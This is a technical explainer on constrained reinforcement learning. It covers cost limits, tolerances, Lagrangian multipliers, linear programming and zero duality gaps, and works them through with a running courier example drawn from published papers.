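# Constrained reinforcement learning: cost limits, tolerances and how they are enforced during policy optimisation

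## Rewards, costs and limits in a Markov decision process

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can while keeping one or more accumulated costs below fixed limits. The agent may be a robot, a driving program or a language model. The designer defines each cost separately from the reward and sets its limit. Liu, Halev and Liu give examples in *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning*: a robot that has to finish its tasks on a finite supply of energy, a family on a shared phone plan whose members may exceed their portions only so often, and a drone that should fly fast and far without damaging itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent maximises a single reward without such limits and may try anything that raises it.

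### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. At each time step t, the agent observes a state s_t and picks an action a_t. The environment then returns a numerical reward r_t and draws the next state from the transition distribution P(s'|s, a). "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent chooses action a in state s. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, not on the time step. A deterministic policy puts all its probability on one action in each state.

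The agent's aim is a long-run total in which later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, and the reward return of a policy is the expected sum:

J_r(π) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ]

The value V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows the policy π. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better or worse action a is than what the policy does on average in that state.

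For example, a courier in a single-state process can make each delivery "fast", for reward 1, or "slow", for reward 0.4. The discount factor is 0.9, so a constant reward of x per step gives a return of 10x. If the courier chooses "fast" with probability p every time, the reward return is 10 × (p + 0.4(1 − p)) = 4 + 6p, which is 7 at p = 0.5. Making one fast delivery and then returning to p = 0.5 gives 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3, so "fast" has an advantage of 0.3. The same calculation for "slow" gives an advantage of −0.3.

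### Policy gradients and why steps stay short

When the policy is a neural network with parameters θ, learning means pushing θ uphill on J_r. A policy-gradient method runs the current policy for a while, estimates an advantage Â_t for each action that the policy took, and forms

ĝ = average over t of ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) · Â_t

A step along ĝ makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. For the courier, the advantage of "fast" is 0.6(1 − p), which is positive for every p below 1. Each step therefore raises p, and training moves toward a policy where the courier always goes fast and earns 10.

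The hard part is how far to move. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from an exact formula for the gain of a new policy π' over the current policy π: add up π's advantages over all the states and actions that π' would visit. Nobody has data from π' yet, so they replace the formula with a surrogate, which uses the action probabilities of π' but the state visits of π:

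L_π(π') = J_r(π) + Σ_s ρ_π(s) Σ_a π'(a|s) A_π(s, a)

Here ρ_π(s) is the discounted number of visits that π pays to state s. At π' = π the surrogate has the right value and the right slope. A small enough step that improves the surrogate will therefore improve the true return, but the slope gives no clue as to how small is small enough. (With only one state, the courier's surrogate happens to be exact. The error comes in once actions change where the agent ends up.)

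Their answer is a bound on the error. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

J_r(π') ≥ L_π(π') − C · max_s KL(π, π'), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest advantage in absolute value. An algorithm that maximised the right-hand side would never get worse, at least with exact advantages. It would also hardly move, because at γ = 0.99 the constant C is 39,600 times ε. So the practical algorithm, TRPO, drops the penalty and maximises the surrogate subject to an average KL divergence of at most δ, a number that the user picks. The region within δ is the "trust region". TRPO thus solves a constrained problem at every update, but δ only limits the length of a step. It puts no limit on what the agent does in the world.

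Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets a similar effect with ordinary gradient steps. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, multiply each advantage by the ratio between the new and the old probability of the action, and stop counting any further gain once that ratio leaves the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. This ε is a setting, such as 0.2, and is unrelated to the ε in the bound. With that setting, a courier who starts an update at p = 0.5 has no incentive to raise p above 0.6 before collecting fresh data. When a change in the ratio makes the objective worse, the full loss still counts.

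PPO needs a restraint on how far the policy changes because it takes many gradient steps on the same batch of data. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the average was −0.39 without any restraint and 0.82 with clipping at 0.2. The first average is negative because of a single task, the running "half cheetah", so the gap overstates the typical damage. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), a later paper that takes PPO as its starting point, ranks it among the most popular on-policy algorithms, which learn from data that the current policy has just collected.

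### Adding costs and limits

Nothing so far discourages the courier from going fast every time. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds m cost functions c_1, …, c_m, each of which assigns a number to every step just as the reward does, and m limits b_1, …, b_m. The cost return has the same form as the reward return:

J_i(π) = E[ c_i at step 0 + γ · c_i at step 1 + γ² · c_i at step 2 + … ]

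A policy is feasible if all its cost returns respect their limits, and the agent's problem becomes:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_i(π) ≤ b_i for every i

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses this form. It also defines a value and an advantage for each cost by replacing the reward with c_i, so surrogates and error bounds carry over from rewards to costs. Many cost functions are binary. In Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks from *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), the default cost is 1 on a step where the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone, and 0 otherwise. A minimum on a desirable quantity can also be written as a cost limit by negating both sides of the inequality.

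The formulation assumes that at least one feasible policy exists. It limits the expected total cost, which is weaker than limiting the cost of each run or each step. A separately chosen tolerance determines whether a cost return slightly above b_i is acceptable.

The standard theory comes from Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as one controller with several objectives, including short delays and high throughput, which are goals from communication networks rather than robotics. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) reports that Altman established that a CMDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that is stationary but may have to randomise. An ordinary finite Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy.

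The courier example shows why a constrained problem can require a randomised policy. Suppose a fast delivery has cost 1, a slow one has cost 0, and the limit on the cost return is 3. A courier who goes fast with probability p has a cost return of 10p, so the limit allows any p up to 0.3. The reward return, 4 + 6p, rises with p, so the best choice is p = 0.3, which gives a return of 5.8. The only deterministic stationary policies are "always fast", which has a cost return of 10 and exceeds the limit, and "always slow", which has a cost return of 0 and a reward return of 4. The best deterministic stationary policy within the limit therefore earns almost a third less than the best randomised one.

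Kushwaha and colleagues link randomisation to the presence of multiple constraints, but here one constraint is enough. However, the best policy must randomise only if policies can depend on nothing but the state. A courier that also tracks the time step could follow a fixed timetable, fast at steps 0, 1, 2 and 12 and slow otherwise. The cost return is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.28, or about 2.99, and the reward return is about 5.8. The timetable incurs the same cost on every run, whereas the randomising courier incurs 3 on average and more than that on some runs. Most deep reinforcement learning trains stationary policies that output probabilities, so p = 0.3 is the natural benchmark for the algorithms.

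### Why state a limit and not a weight

A simpler way to discourage fast deliveries is to subtract w times the cost from the reward and run an ordinary algorithm on the difference. For the courier, "fast" is then worth 1 − w per step and "slow" is still worth 0.4. With w = 0.5 the best policy is always to deliver fast, at more than three times the permitted cost, and with w = 0.7 it is always to deliver slowly. The switch happens at w = 0.6, where every p does equally well, so the weighted objective does not single out p = 0.3. If the reward for a slow delivery rises to 0.7, the switching point drops to w = 0.3 and a weight of 0.5 goes from too lenient to too strict, whereas the limit of 3 still permits the same cost.

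*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues for limits over weights in deep learning generally. A limit has the same units as the thing it limits. A weight has no meaning alone, because it only sets an exchange rate between quantities that may have different units, and it rarely transfers from one task or network to another. Weights are even harder to choose when there are several constraints, since the designer has to set them all jointly. In reinforcement learning, discounting complicates the units of a limit. The courier with p = 0.3 has a cost return of 3 but makes about thirty fast deliveries in every hundred. The designer can work out this conversion from γ before training starts, but can't calculate the right weight without already knowing how reward and cost trade off in the task.

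Ray and colleagues note that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the correct penalty weight before training. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Designers therefore try different weights, each of which requires a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven runs to bring one network to a target level of sparsity. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a grid search over penalty weights for a navigation task in which the agent had to stay out of lava. When this requirement conflicted with reaching the goal, most settings failed because the agent either broke the requirement or navigated badly.

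Choosing a penalty weight is also a problem, though a milder one, in the policy update itself. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" (Schulman et al.) explains that TRPO limits the KL divergence instead of penalising it because a single weight is hard to choose across problems, or even within one problem as learning proceeds. However, fixed weights of 1, 3 and 10 performed similarly in the paper's own tests, scoring 0.71, 0.72 and 0.69 on seven robot tasks. The harm from a wrong weight evidently depends on the case, and is probably smallest when, as here, the exact value of the penalised quantity matters little.

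Ramirez and colleagues draw roughly the same line. They accept penalties for soft preferences and object only when a requirement is non-negotiable. Part of their reason is accountability. A trained policy either meets a limit such as "the cost return is at most 3" or does not, and raising the limit visibly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes it too, but looks like routine tuning. Ray and colleagues add that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A limit can be set at that point, whereas a fixed weight keeps rewarding unnecessary reductions. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025), a robotics paper, goes further and proposes dropping the reward and building tasks solely out of constraints, so that training balances the objectives automatically.

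Constraints do not help if the cost function is wrong. Ray and colleagues consider the objection that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the costs, where a designer can just as easily forget something. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human feedback can also learn costs, and they conjecture that a learned cost would transfer between tasks better than a learned reward. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next, while "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. They also acknowledge that a CMDP defines which policies are feasible but gives no method for keeping the agent within the limits while it is still learning.

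## What a limit and a tolerance mean in practice

A designer who writes J_i(π) ≤ b_i must also decide what b_i counts and how far a measured cost may exceed it before the policy fails. The answers depend on the discount factor and the number of episodes used for each measurement, so a limit of 25 can be strict in one program and lax in another. Safety Gym supplies costs but no limit, because Ray and colleagues regard the limit as the human designer's choice.

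### Cost limits and utility floors

Some papers cap a cost, and others put a floor under a utility, meaning something the agent should collect enough of. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, require a utility return of at least b, where each step has a utility between 0 and 1. The two forms are interchangeable. Let the courier's utility be 1 − c, so that a slow delivery has utility 1 and a fast one has utility 0. The utility return is then

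J_u(π) = 1/(1 − γ) − J_c(π) = 10 − J_c(π)

and J_c(π) ≤ 3 holds exactly when J_u(π) ≥ 7. A courier who goes fast with probability 0.35 misses both by 0.5, so a tolerance has the same size in either form.

When episodes can end early, an agent can reach a floor on the undiscounted utility 1 − c by prolonging the episode with safe steps, without avoiding any unsafe ones. This is possible because the utility over an episode of T steps adds up to T minus the total cost. Using −c as the utility and −b as the floor avoids this problem for any episode length.

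Sometimes it is more natural to set a floor on return than a limit on cost. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), the agent minimises a cost while keeping its return above a floor. The designer can state the floor per step and multiply it by the sum of the discounts, 1/(1 − γ), to get the floor on the discounted return. For the courier, a floor of 0.7 per step becomes 7.

### Discounted limits and episode budgets

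Most of the theory uses discounted returns, and the benchmark suite *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) also states its thresholds against an infinite discounted sum. But in practice, people tend to count unsafe steps per episode. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran Safety-Gymnasium tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and an undiscounted budget of 25. The limit has to be on the same scale as the cost return, as Lim and Yoo (2026) note in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*.

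*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a conversion for costs of 0 or 1. If f is the permitted fraction of unsafe steps and N is the length of the episode, then

discounted limit = f · (1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ)

A budget of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 means f = 0.025, which gives a discounted limit of about 2.5 at γ = 0.99. The paper's tasks allowed one unsafe step in ten, which gives a limit of 10. Mistakenly using 25 as the limit in a discounted test permits about 250 unsafe steps per episode.

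The formula is right only if the unsafe steps fall evenly across the episode, so a discounted limit cannot fully replace an episode budget. Twenty-five unsafe steps have a discounted cost of about 22 at the start of the episode but only about 0.001 at the end. A robot that behaves safely for 400 steps and unsafely for the remaining 600 has a discounted cost of about 1.8, which is within a limit of 2.5.

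A third scale is the long-run average cost per step, which weights early and late steps equally. *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, by Singh, Gupta and Shroff, uses it for agents that run continuously, without episodes. Its example is a battery-powered radio transmitter that should use little power while keeping its average queue of data packets below a user-specified threshold. Over T steps the budget is T times the limit, and the "cost regret" is the amount by which the actual cost exceeds that budget. A limit of 0.025 per step allows a total cost of 25 after 1,000 steps and 250 after 10,000.

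### What training programs compare with the limit

OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, includes a version of PPO that subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage. The library's documentation, in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, gives the rule for adjusting the multiplier λ. In the notation used here, it is

new λ = max(0, λ + learning rate × (J_c(π) − b_c))

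In the formula, J_c(π) looks like the cost return of a CMDP. In the code, the λ update uses the logged cost per episode, which OmniSafe tracks with a counter that it resets whenever an episode ends. The policy update then applies the new λ to cost advantages, which come from a learned value function. Tetteh and Fleming describe a similar difference in the implementations they tested, which train value functions on discounted targets but are evaluated on undiscounted totals.

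A user of such a program can enter 25 directly, and λ will rise as long as the average episode cost is above 25. Discounting affects only which actions the penalty discourages. At γ = 0.99, an unsafe step 200 steps ahead counts for 13% of an immediate one, so the penalty barely discourages the actions that lead to it. The mismatch between the undiscounted limit and the discounted penalty probably does little harm when unsafe steps soon follow the actions that cause them, and more when they come much later. In both cases, convergence proofs for the discounted problem don't strictly apply to the program.

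Other algorithms compare the limit with a discounted quantity. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) treats an action in a given state as unsafe if its discounted cost value exceeds the limit. *CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021), which alternates between reward updates and cost updates, estimates each cost return from discounted action values. A user with an episode budget has to convert it to a discounted value before running either method. Two papers that report results "at a limit of 25" may therefore have enforced very different limits.

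### Why estimated costs need a tolerance

A training program can only estimate J_c(π) by averaging over a batch of episodes, and episode costs can vary enormously. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10 and its standard deviation is 30. The standard error of an average over n episodes is the standard deviation divided by √n, so 40 episodes give a standard error of about 4.7, and reducing it to 1 takes 900 episodes. An on-policy program needs that many new episodes after every update to keep the same precision, since the old ones came from a different policy.

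If unsafe behaviour increases reward, the best policy usually has a true cost exactly at the limit, here 25. Such a policy is feasible, but with the same spread as before, its average over 40 episodes will exceed 25 about half the time, and a program without a tolerance would then reject it. A tolerance of 5 lowers the rejection rate to roughly one in seven, but a policy with a true cost of 30 now passes half the time. Only more episodes reduce both kinds of error at once.

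More data does not correct a cost estimate if the data come from earlier policies. Lim and Yoo study training with a very large number of simulators in parallel, where the program updates the policy after only a few steps in each. With an update every 20 steps, an episode of 1,000 steps spans 50 successive policies, so its total cost does not measure the cost of any one of them. Many batches also contain no finished episode. Lim and Yoo start groups of simulators at different points in the episode, so that each batch holds a short segment from every part of it, all produced by the current policy. The program then adds up the segments' costs to estimate the cost of a whole episode. Some bias remains, because earlier policies influenced the states in which the segments begin.

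Lim and Yoo then make the test stricter to cover what they cannot measure exactly:

Ĵ_c(π) + κ ≤ b_c

Here Ĵ_c(π) is the estimate and κ is the sum of an allowance for sampling noise and an allowance for the remaining bias. If a policy passes, its true cost return respects the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user picks δ. This holds only if the second allowance really does bound the bias, and in practice they estimate the bias with a learned model. The first allowance comes from a standard inequality in statistics:

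noise allowance = √(2S² ln(2/δ)/n) + 7R ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

where S is the standard deviation in the sample, R is the largest possible cost and n is the number of independent measurements.

Applied to whole episodes with S = 30, R = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives an allowance of about 234 for 40 episodes, so no policy could pass a limit of 25. The allowance falls to about 12 for 900 episodes and 3.4 for 4,096. Most of it comes from the term with R, which accounts for the possibility that the sample missed a rare kind of episode with a very high cost. This guarantee needs far more data than one would expect from the standard error, and massively parallel simulation is one of the few settings where a program might collect that much for every update.

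### Four uses of the word "tolerance"

A number described in a paper as a tolerance, an accuracy or a margin may have any of four roles, and its symbol does not show which. Liu and colleagues write ε for the limit and η for a cost threshold, while OmniSafe's η_λ is a learning rate. In this report, η is the permitted excess.

**Slack in the training test.** CRPO treats a constraint as satisfied while Ĵ_i(π) ≤ b_i + η. If the estimate is off by at most e, a policy that passes has a true cost return of at most b_i + η + e. The user chooses η, but the convergence proof prescribes its size. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Xu and colleagues make η proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of policy updates, so halving η takes four times as many updates. For neural networks, they add a term that shrinks only with the eighth root of the network's width. Halving that term takes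 a network 256 times as wide, and the prescribed η never reaches zero for a network of fixed width. In their experiments on two simulated control tasks, they set η to 0.5 and found that a wide range of values worked about equally well.

Slack lets a policy collect more reward by incurring more cost. With η = 0.5 the courier can raise the cost return from 3 to 3.5 by going fast with probability 0.35 instead of 0.3. The reward return then rises from 5.8 to 6.1, a gain of about 5% without any better learning. A reader who saw only the rewards would credit that gain to the algorithm. The courier gains 0.6 of reward per unit of cost, which is also the fixed penalty weight at which the penalty switched from too lenient to too strict. In general the rate isn't constant. Ding and colleagues use the fact that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the limit, so each further unit of slack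 brings the same gain as the one before or a smaller one.

The number of extra unsafe steps that a given η permits also depends on the scale of the limit. With γ = 0.99, an η of 0.5 on a discounted limit corresponds to five extra unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000, which is a fifth of a budget of 25. On an undiscounted count, the same η corresponds to half a step.

**Accuracy of the returned policy.** Convergence theorems often guarantee a constraint violation of at most ε, a number that need not appear anywhere in the program. The user chooses ε, and a smaller value requires more computation. For the method of Ding and colleagues, the number of updates grows as 1/ε² with exact gradients, and the number of sampled trajectories grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes four times the updates or sixteen times the trajectories. Ding and colleagues average the violation over all the policies visited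 during training, so a run that alternates between cost returns of 0 and 6 satisfies a limit of 3 with ε = 0.

A designer who distrusts the estimates or the simulator can add a **safety margin** κ by training against b − κ while keeping b as the real requirement. Lim and Yoo compute κ from data, but many designers will just pick a value. The margin reduces reward. With κ = 0.5, the courier has to stay at a cost return of 2.5 and earns 5.5. A margin can also offset the training slack η. If κ = η, the program accepts estimates only up to b.

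How much a margin reduces reward depends heavily on the task. Tetteh and Fleming wanted the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes to be within the budget, which is stricter than a limit on the expected cost. On the two locomotion tasks with the most severe violations, training with a lower internal budget achieved this, and the robots still performed well. On a navigation task crowded with hazards, they tried several stronger forms of constraint. The return fell towards zero as the penalties grew, and the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was still more than five times the budget. They suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go to complete the task, in which case a tighter limit mostly trains it to stop attempting the task.

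A benchmark's designers decide how large a breach still counts as compliance. Ray and colleagues divide an agent's excess cost over the limit by that of an agent trained without constraints, and count any cost below the limit as zero excess. They ask for an average score of zero, "or within noise of zero".

Some allowance is necessary here because noise can only raise such a score. Suppose a policy has a true cost of exactly 25, the evaluation uses 40 episodes with a standard error of 4.7, and the unconstrained agent has a cost of 60. The measured excess will average about 1.9, for a score of 0.054, even though the policy's true cost is within the limit. An algorithm that trained with deliberate slack and settled at a true cost slightly above 25 could get a similar score. To tell the two apart, a reader needs to know the η used in training and the number of evaluation episodes.

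## Linear programming and duality: exact solutions when the model is known

A training program needs a tolerance because it can only estimate cost returns. A designer who knows the transition distribution P(s'|s, a) can calculate these returns. If there are also finitely many states and actions, a standard linear programming solver can find the best feasible policy exactly. Few real tasks meet these conditions, but the exact solution shows where Lagrange multipliers come from and why knowing the right multiplier is not enough to find the right policy.

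### Counting visits instead of choosing actions

Returns depend on the policy in a complicated way, because a change of action in one state alters how often the agent reaches the others. The linear programme avoids this by working with the occupancy measure, which is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s:

x_π(s, a) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · 1{s_t = s, a_t = a} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A courier who goes fast with probability 0.3 has an occupancy of 3 for "fast" and 7 for "slow". The total is always 1/(1 − γ), or 10 in this case. Both kinds of return are now weighted sums:

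J_r(π) = Σ x_π(s, a) r(s, a) and J_i(π) = Σ x_π(s, a) c_i(s, a)

Many papers, including *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Zadorojniy and Shwartz, 2005), multiply the occupancy measure by 1 − γ so that it sums to 1, like a probability distribution. The limit must then be multiplied by the same factor, which lowers the courier's from 3 to 0.3. Kushwaha and colleagues include the factor in their definition but leave the limit unscaled. Taken literally, their programme would compare a cost of at most 1 with a limit of 3, so the courier could go fast every time.

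With μ(s) as the probability of starting in state s, the linear programme is:

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

- Σ x(s, a) c_i(s, a) ≤ b_i for every constraint i
- Σ_a x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s', a'} P(s|s', a') x(s', a') for every state s
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a

The second line, the flow constraint, requires the visits to a state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. For the courier's single state it reads x(fast) + x(slow) = 1 + 0.9 × (x(fast) + x(slow)), so the two occupancies add to 10. The limit requires x(fast) ≤ 3. Since a fast delivery earns more than a slow one, the solution is x(fast) = 3 and x(slow) = 7, with a reward return of 3 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8.

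To turn the solution into a policy, the designer divides each occupancy by the total for its state:

π(a|s) = x(s, a) / Σ_{a'} x(s, a')

This gives 3/10 for "fast". In a state that the agent never visits, any action will do. Zadorojniy and Shwartz restate the theorems from Altman's book that justify this step. Every solution of the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy, and policies that use the time step or the whole history add no new occupancy measures. The courier's earlier timetable, which goes fast at steps 0, 1, 2 and 12, has the same occupancy measure as going fast with probability 0.299 every time, because occupancy measures contain only expected counts.

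### How much randomness an optimal policy needs

Another theorem of Altman's, which Zadorojniy and Shwartz also restate, limits how much an optimal policy has to randomise. With m constraints, some optimal policy uses at most m actions in total beyond the first in each state. This is because the linear programme has one flow equation for each of the |S| states and m limits, so it has an optimal solution with at most |S| + m non-zero occupancies, and every visited state needs at least one of them. Under a single constraint, the agent can therefore take a fixed action in every state except at most one, where it mixes two.

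*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* extends the bound to countably infinite state spaces. It also proves that some optimal policy stops randomising after a fixed step. The courier could go fast at steps 0, 1 and 2, go fast at step 3 with probability of about 0.4, and then stay slow forever. This policy uses the whole limit of 3 and randomises only once, instead of at every delivery. For long-run average costs, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that the agent needs to randomise in at most m states. This result assumes that, under every deterministic policy, the agent ends up in the same set of states wherever it starts.

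Unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process, the best policy can depend on where the agent starts, because all starting states share one limit. Suppose half the courier's runs began in a separate district where going fast gained twice as much. The best policy would use the allowance there first and go slowly elsewhere. If no runs began there, the policy could use the allowance on the other runs.

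Small changes to the limit are easier to handle. Zadorojniy and Shwartz prove that if an optimal policy for a problem with one constraint mixes two actions in one state, changing only the mixing probability keeps it optimal over a range of limits. For the courier, this range is 0 to 10, and the mixing probability at limit b is p = b/10.

The main obstacle to linear programming is the size of the program, which has one variable for every state-action pair. A robot with ten joint readings, each rounded to one of 20 values, has about ten trillion states. The method also requires the transition probabilities P, which the robot's designer rarely knows.

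### The Lagrangian and the dual problem

Another approach is to move the limits into the objective. The Lagrangian gives each constraint a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − Σ_i λ_i (J_i(π) − b_i)

For fixed multipliers, the terms λ_i b_i in the Lagrangian are constant. The rest is the return of an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − Σ λ_i c_i, which any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can try to maximise. The Lagrangian is therefore the penalised return from the first section plus a constant. The constant does not change which policy is best for a given weight, but it makes different weights comparable.

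The dual function is the highest value that the Lagrangian can reach for given multipliers, d(λ) = max_π L(π, λ). A feasible policy never has J_i(π) above b_i, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward return. It follows that d(λ) is an upper bound on the best feasible reward, whatever λ is. The dual problem is to find the λ ≥ 0 that makes this bound as low as possible. For the courier,

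L = 4 + 6p − λ(10p − 3) = 4 + 3λ + (6 − 10λ)p

The sign of 6 − 10λ determines which p is best:

| λ | Best p | Cost return | d(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 0.6 | any | 0 to 10 | 5.8 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The lowest bound, at λ* = 0.6, is 5.8, which equals the best feasible reward from the linear programme. The difference between the two is called the duality gap, and here it is zero.

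### Why the gap is zero

Textbook duality theory guarantees a zero duality gap for convex problems, but this problem is not convex in the policy, because averaging the action probabilities of two feasible policies can produce an infeasible one. Suppose an agent comes to two doors in a row, can go or stop at each, and incurs a cost if it goes through both. "Go, then stop" never incurs the cost. Neither does "stop, then go", because an agent that stops at the first door never reaches the second. The average of these two policies goes with probability 0.5 at each door, so it incurs the cost a quarter of the time.

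Averaging their occupancy measures works better. In the average, half the visits to the first door end in "go" and half in "stop", while every visit to the second door ends in "stop". The corresponding policy goes through the first door with probability 0.5, always stops at the second, and incurs zero cost.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) build their proof in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* on this property. With one constraint, let v(b) be the best reward return under cost limit b. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two limits, some policy has the resulting measure. Its cost return is at most the average of the two limits, and its reward return is the average of the two best reward returns. The best reward return at the average limit is therefore at least that high. The same holds for weighted averages, so v is concave.

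A concave curve never rises above a line that touches it. If the line touching v at b has slope λ*, every policy π satisfies

J_r(π) ≤ v(J_c(π)) ≤ v(b) + λ* (J_c(π) − b)

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ*) ≤ v(b) for every policy, so d(λ*) ≤ v(b). Since d is never below v(b), d(λ*) = v(b). The theorem assumes bounded rewards and costs, and strict feasibility, which guarantees that a touching line of finite slope exists.

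The argument relies on a single, known set of transition probabilities. If the designer knows them only roughly and wants guarantees for the worst case, the duality gap can be positive. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example of such a gap and shows that it is zero when the uncertainty is removed.

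### What the multiplier measures

The proof also shows that λ* is the slope of v, the reward gained per unit of extra limit. For the courier, v(b) = 4 + 0.6b as long as b is between 0 and 10, so λ* = 0.6, which is the rate at which slack in the training test increased reward. If the limit is above 10, the courier can already go fast every time, so a higher limit gains nothing and λ* is 0. With several constraints, the designer can use the multipliers to see which limits would add the most reward per unit if raised, at least for small changes.

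Strict feasibility puts a ceiling on λ*. Suppose that some policy π̄ keeps its cost return at least ξ below the limit. Writing J_r* for the best feasible reward, Ding and colleagues use the zero gap to show that

J_r* = d(λ*) ≥ L(π̄, λ*) ≥ J_r(π̄) + λ* ξ

and therefore λ* ≤ (J_r* − J_r(π̄))/ξ. For the courier, "always slow" has a reward return of 4 and a margin of 3, so the bound is (5.8 − 4)/3 = 0.6. It is exact because v is a straight line here. If v curves, the bound may be too high.

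A designer who doesn't know J_r* can still use the bound. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no two reward returns differ by more than 1/(1 − γ), so the courier's λ* is at most 10/3. A program can cap the multiplier at 10/3 without excluding the right value. The cap becomes less useful as the margin shrinks, and a limit of 0.1 would raise it to 100. With a limit of 0 there is no margin, and every λ from 0.6 upwards solves the courier's dual problem.

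### Neural-network policies

The proof relies on there being a policy for every averaged occupancy measure, and a restricted class of policies may not contain one. If the courier could use only deterministic stationary policies, the best feasible reward would fall to 4. The dual function would stay the same, because either "always fast" or "always slow" attains its value at every λ. The duality gap would therefore be 1.8.

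Paternain and colleagues bound the loss for networks that can imitate any policy closely. "Closely" means that in every state the differences in action probabilities add up to at most ε. The lowest value of the dual function over such networks, D_θ, then satisfies

J_r* ≥ D_θ ≥ J_r* − (R + C Σ_i λ_i) · ε/(1 − γ)

where R and C are the largest possible reward and cost of a step. The λ_i are the optimal multipliers for slightly tighter limits, each reduced by Cε/(1 − γ). For the courier with ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 1.6 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.32, or about 6% of the best reward.

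This is less reassuring when ε is large, as it may be for common networks. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. A driving policy of this kind cannot pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time without sometimes driving straight at it.

Computing d(λ) is also difficult because it requires solving a reinforcement learning problem to its global optimum. Paternain and colleagues assume the learning algorithm always gets within a fixed distance of that optimum. Ding and colleagues object that it is unclear how to find such a solution when the problem isn't convex.

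Paternain and colleagues tested both difficulties on a grid where the agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. The duality gap practically vanished when a shortest-path algorithm solved the inner problem exactly, and closed more slowly when a single policy-gradient step replaced that algorithm. The agent learned to take the safe bridge in both cases. Merging neighbouring squares, so that the policy had to treat them alike, widened the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent found no successful policy. These results support the theory on a small problem with a table of action probabilities, but they are weak evidence about large networks.

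### The tie at the optimal multiplier

A zero gap means that the dual problem gives the right value, but maximising the Lagrangian at λ* may still give the wrong policy. At λ = 0.6 all values of p tie, as they did under a fixed penalty weight of 0.6, so an algorithm that maximises the courier's Lagrangian may return "always fast". A slightly different multiplier doesn't help. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls fixing λ and treating the rest as an ordinary problem the "scalarization fallacy".

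The tie in the courier example occurs in every constrained problem that can only be solved by randomising. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that every optimal policy of the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, though other policies may maximise it too. With λ fixed, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. If the constrained problem requires randomising, this deterministic policy cannot solve it, so it must tie at λ* with the randomised policy that does.

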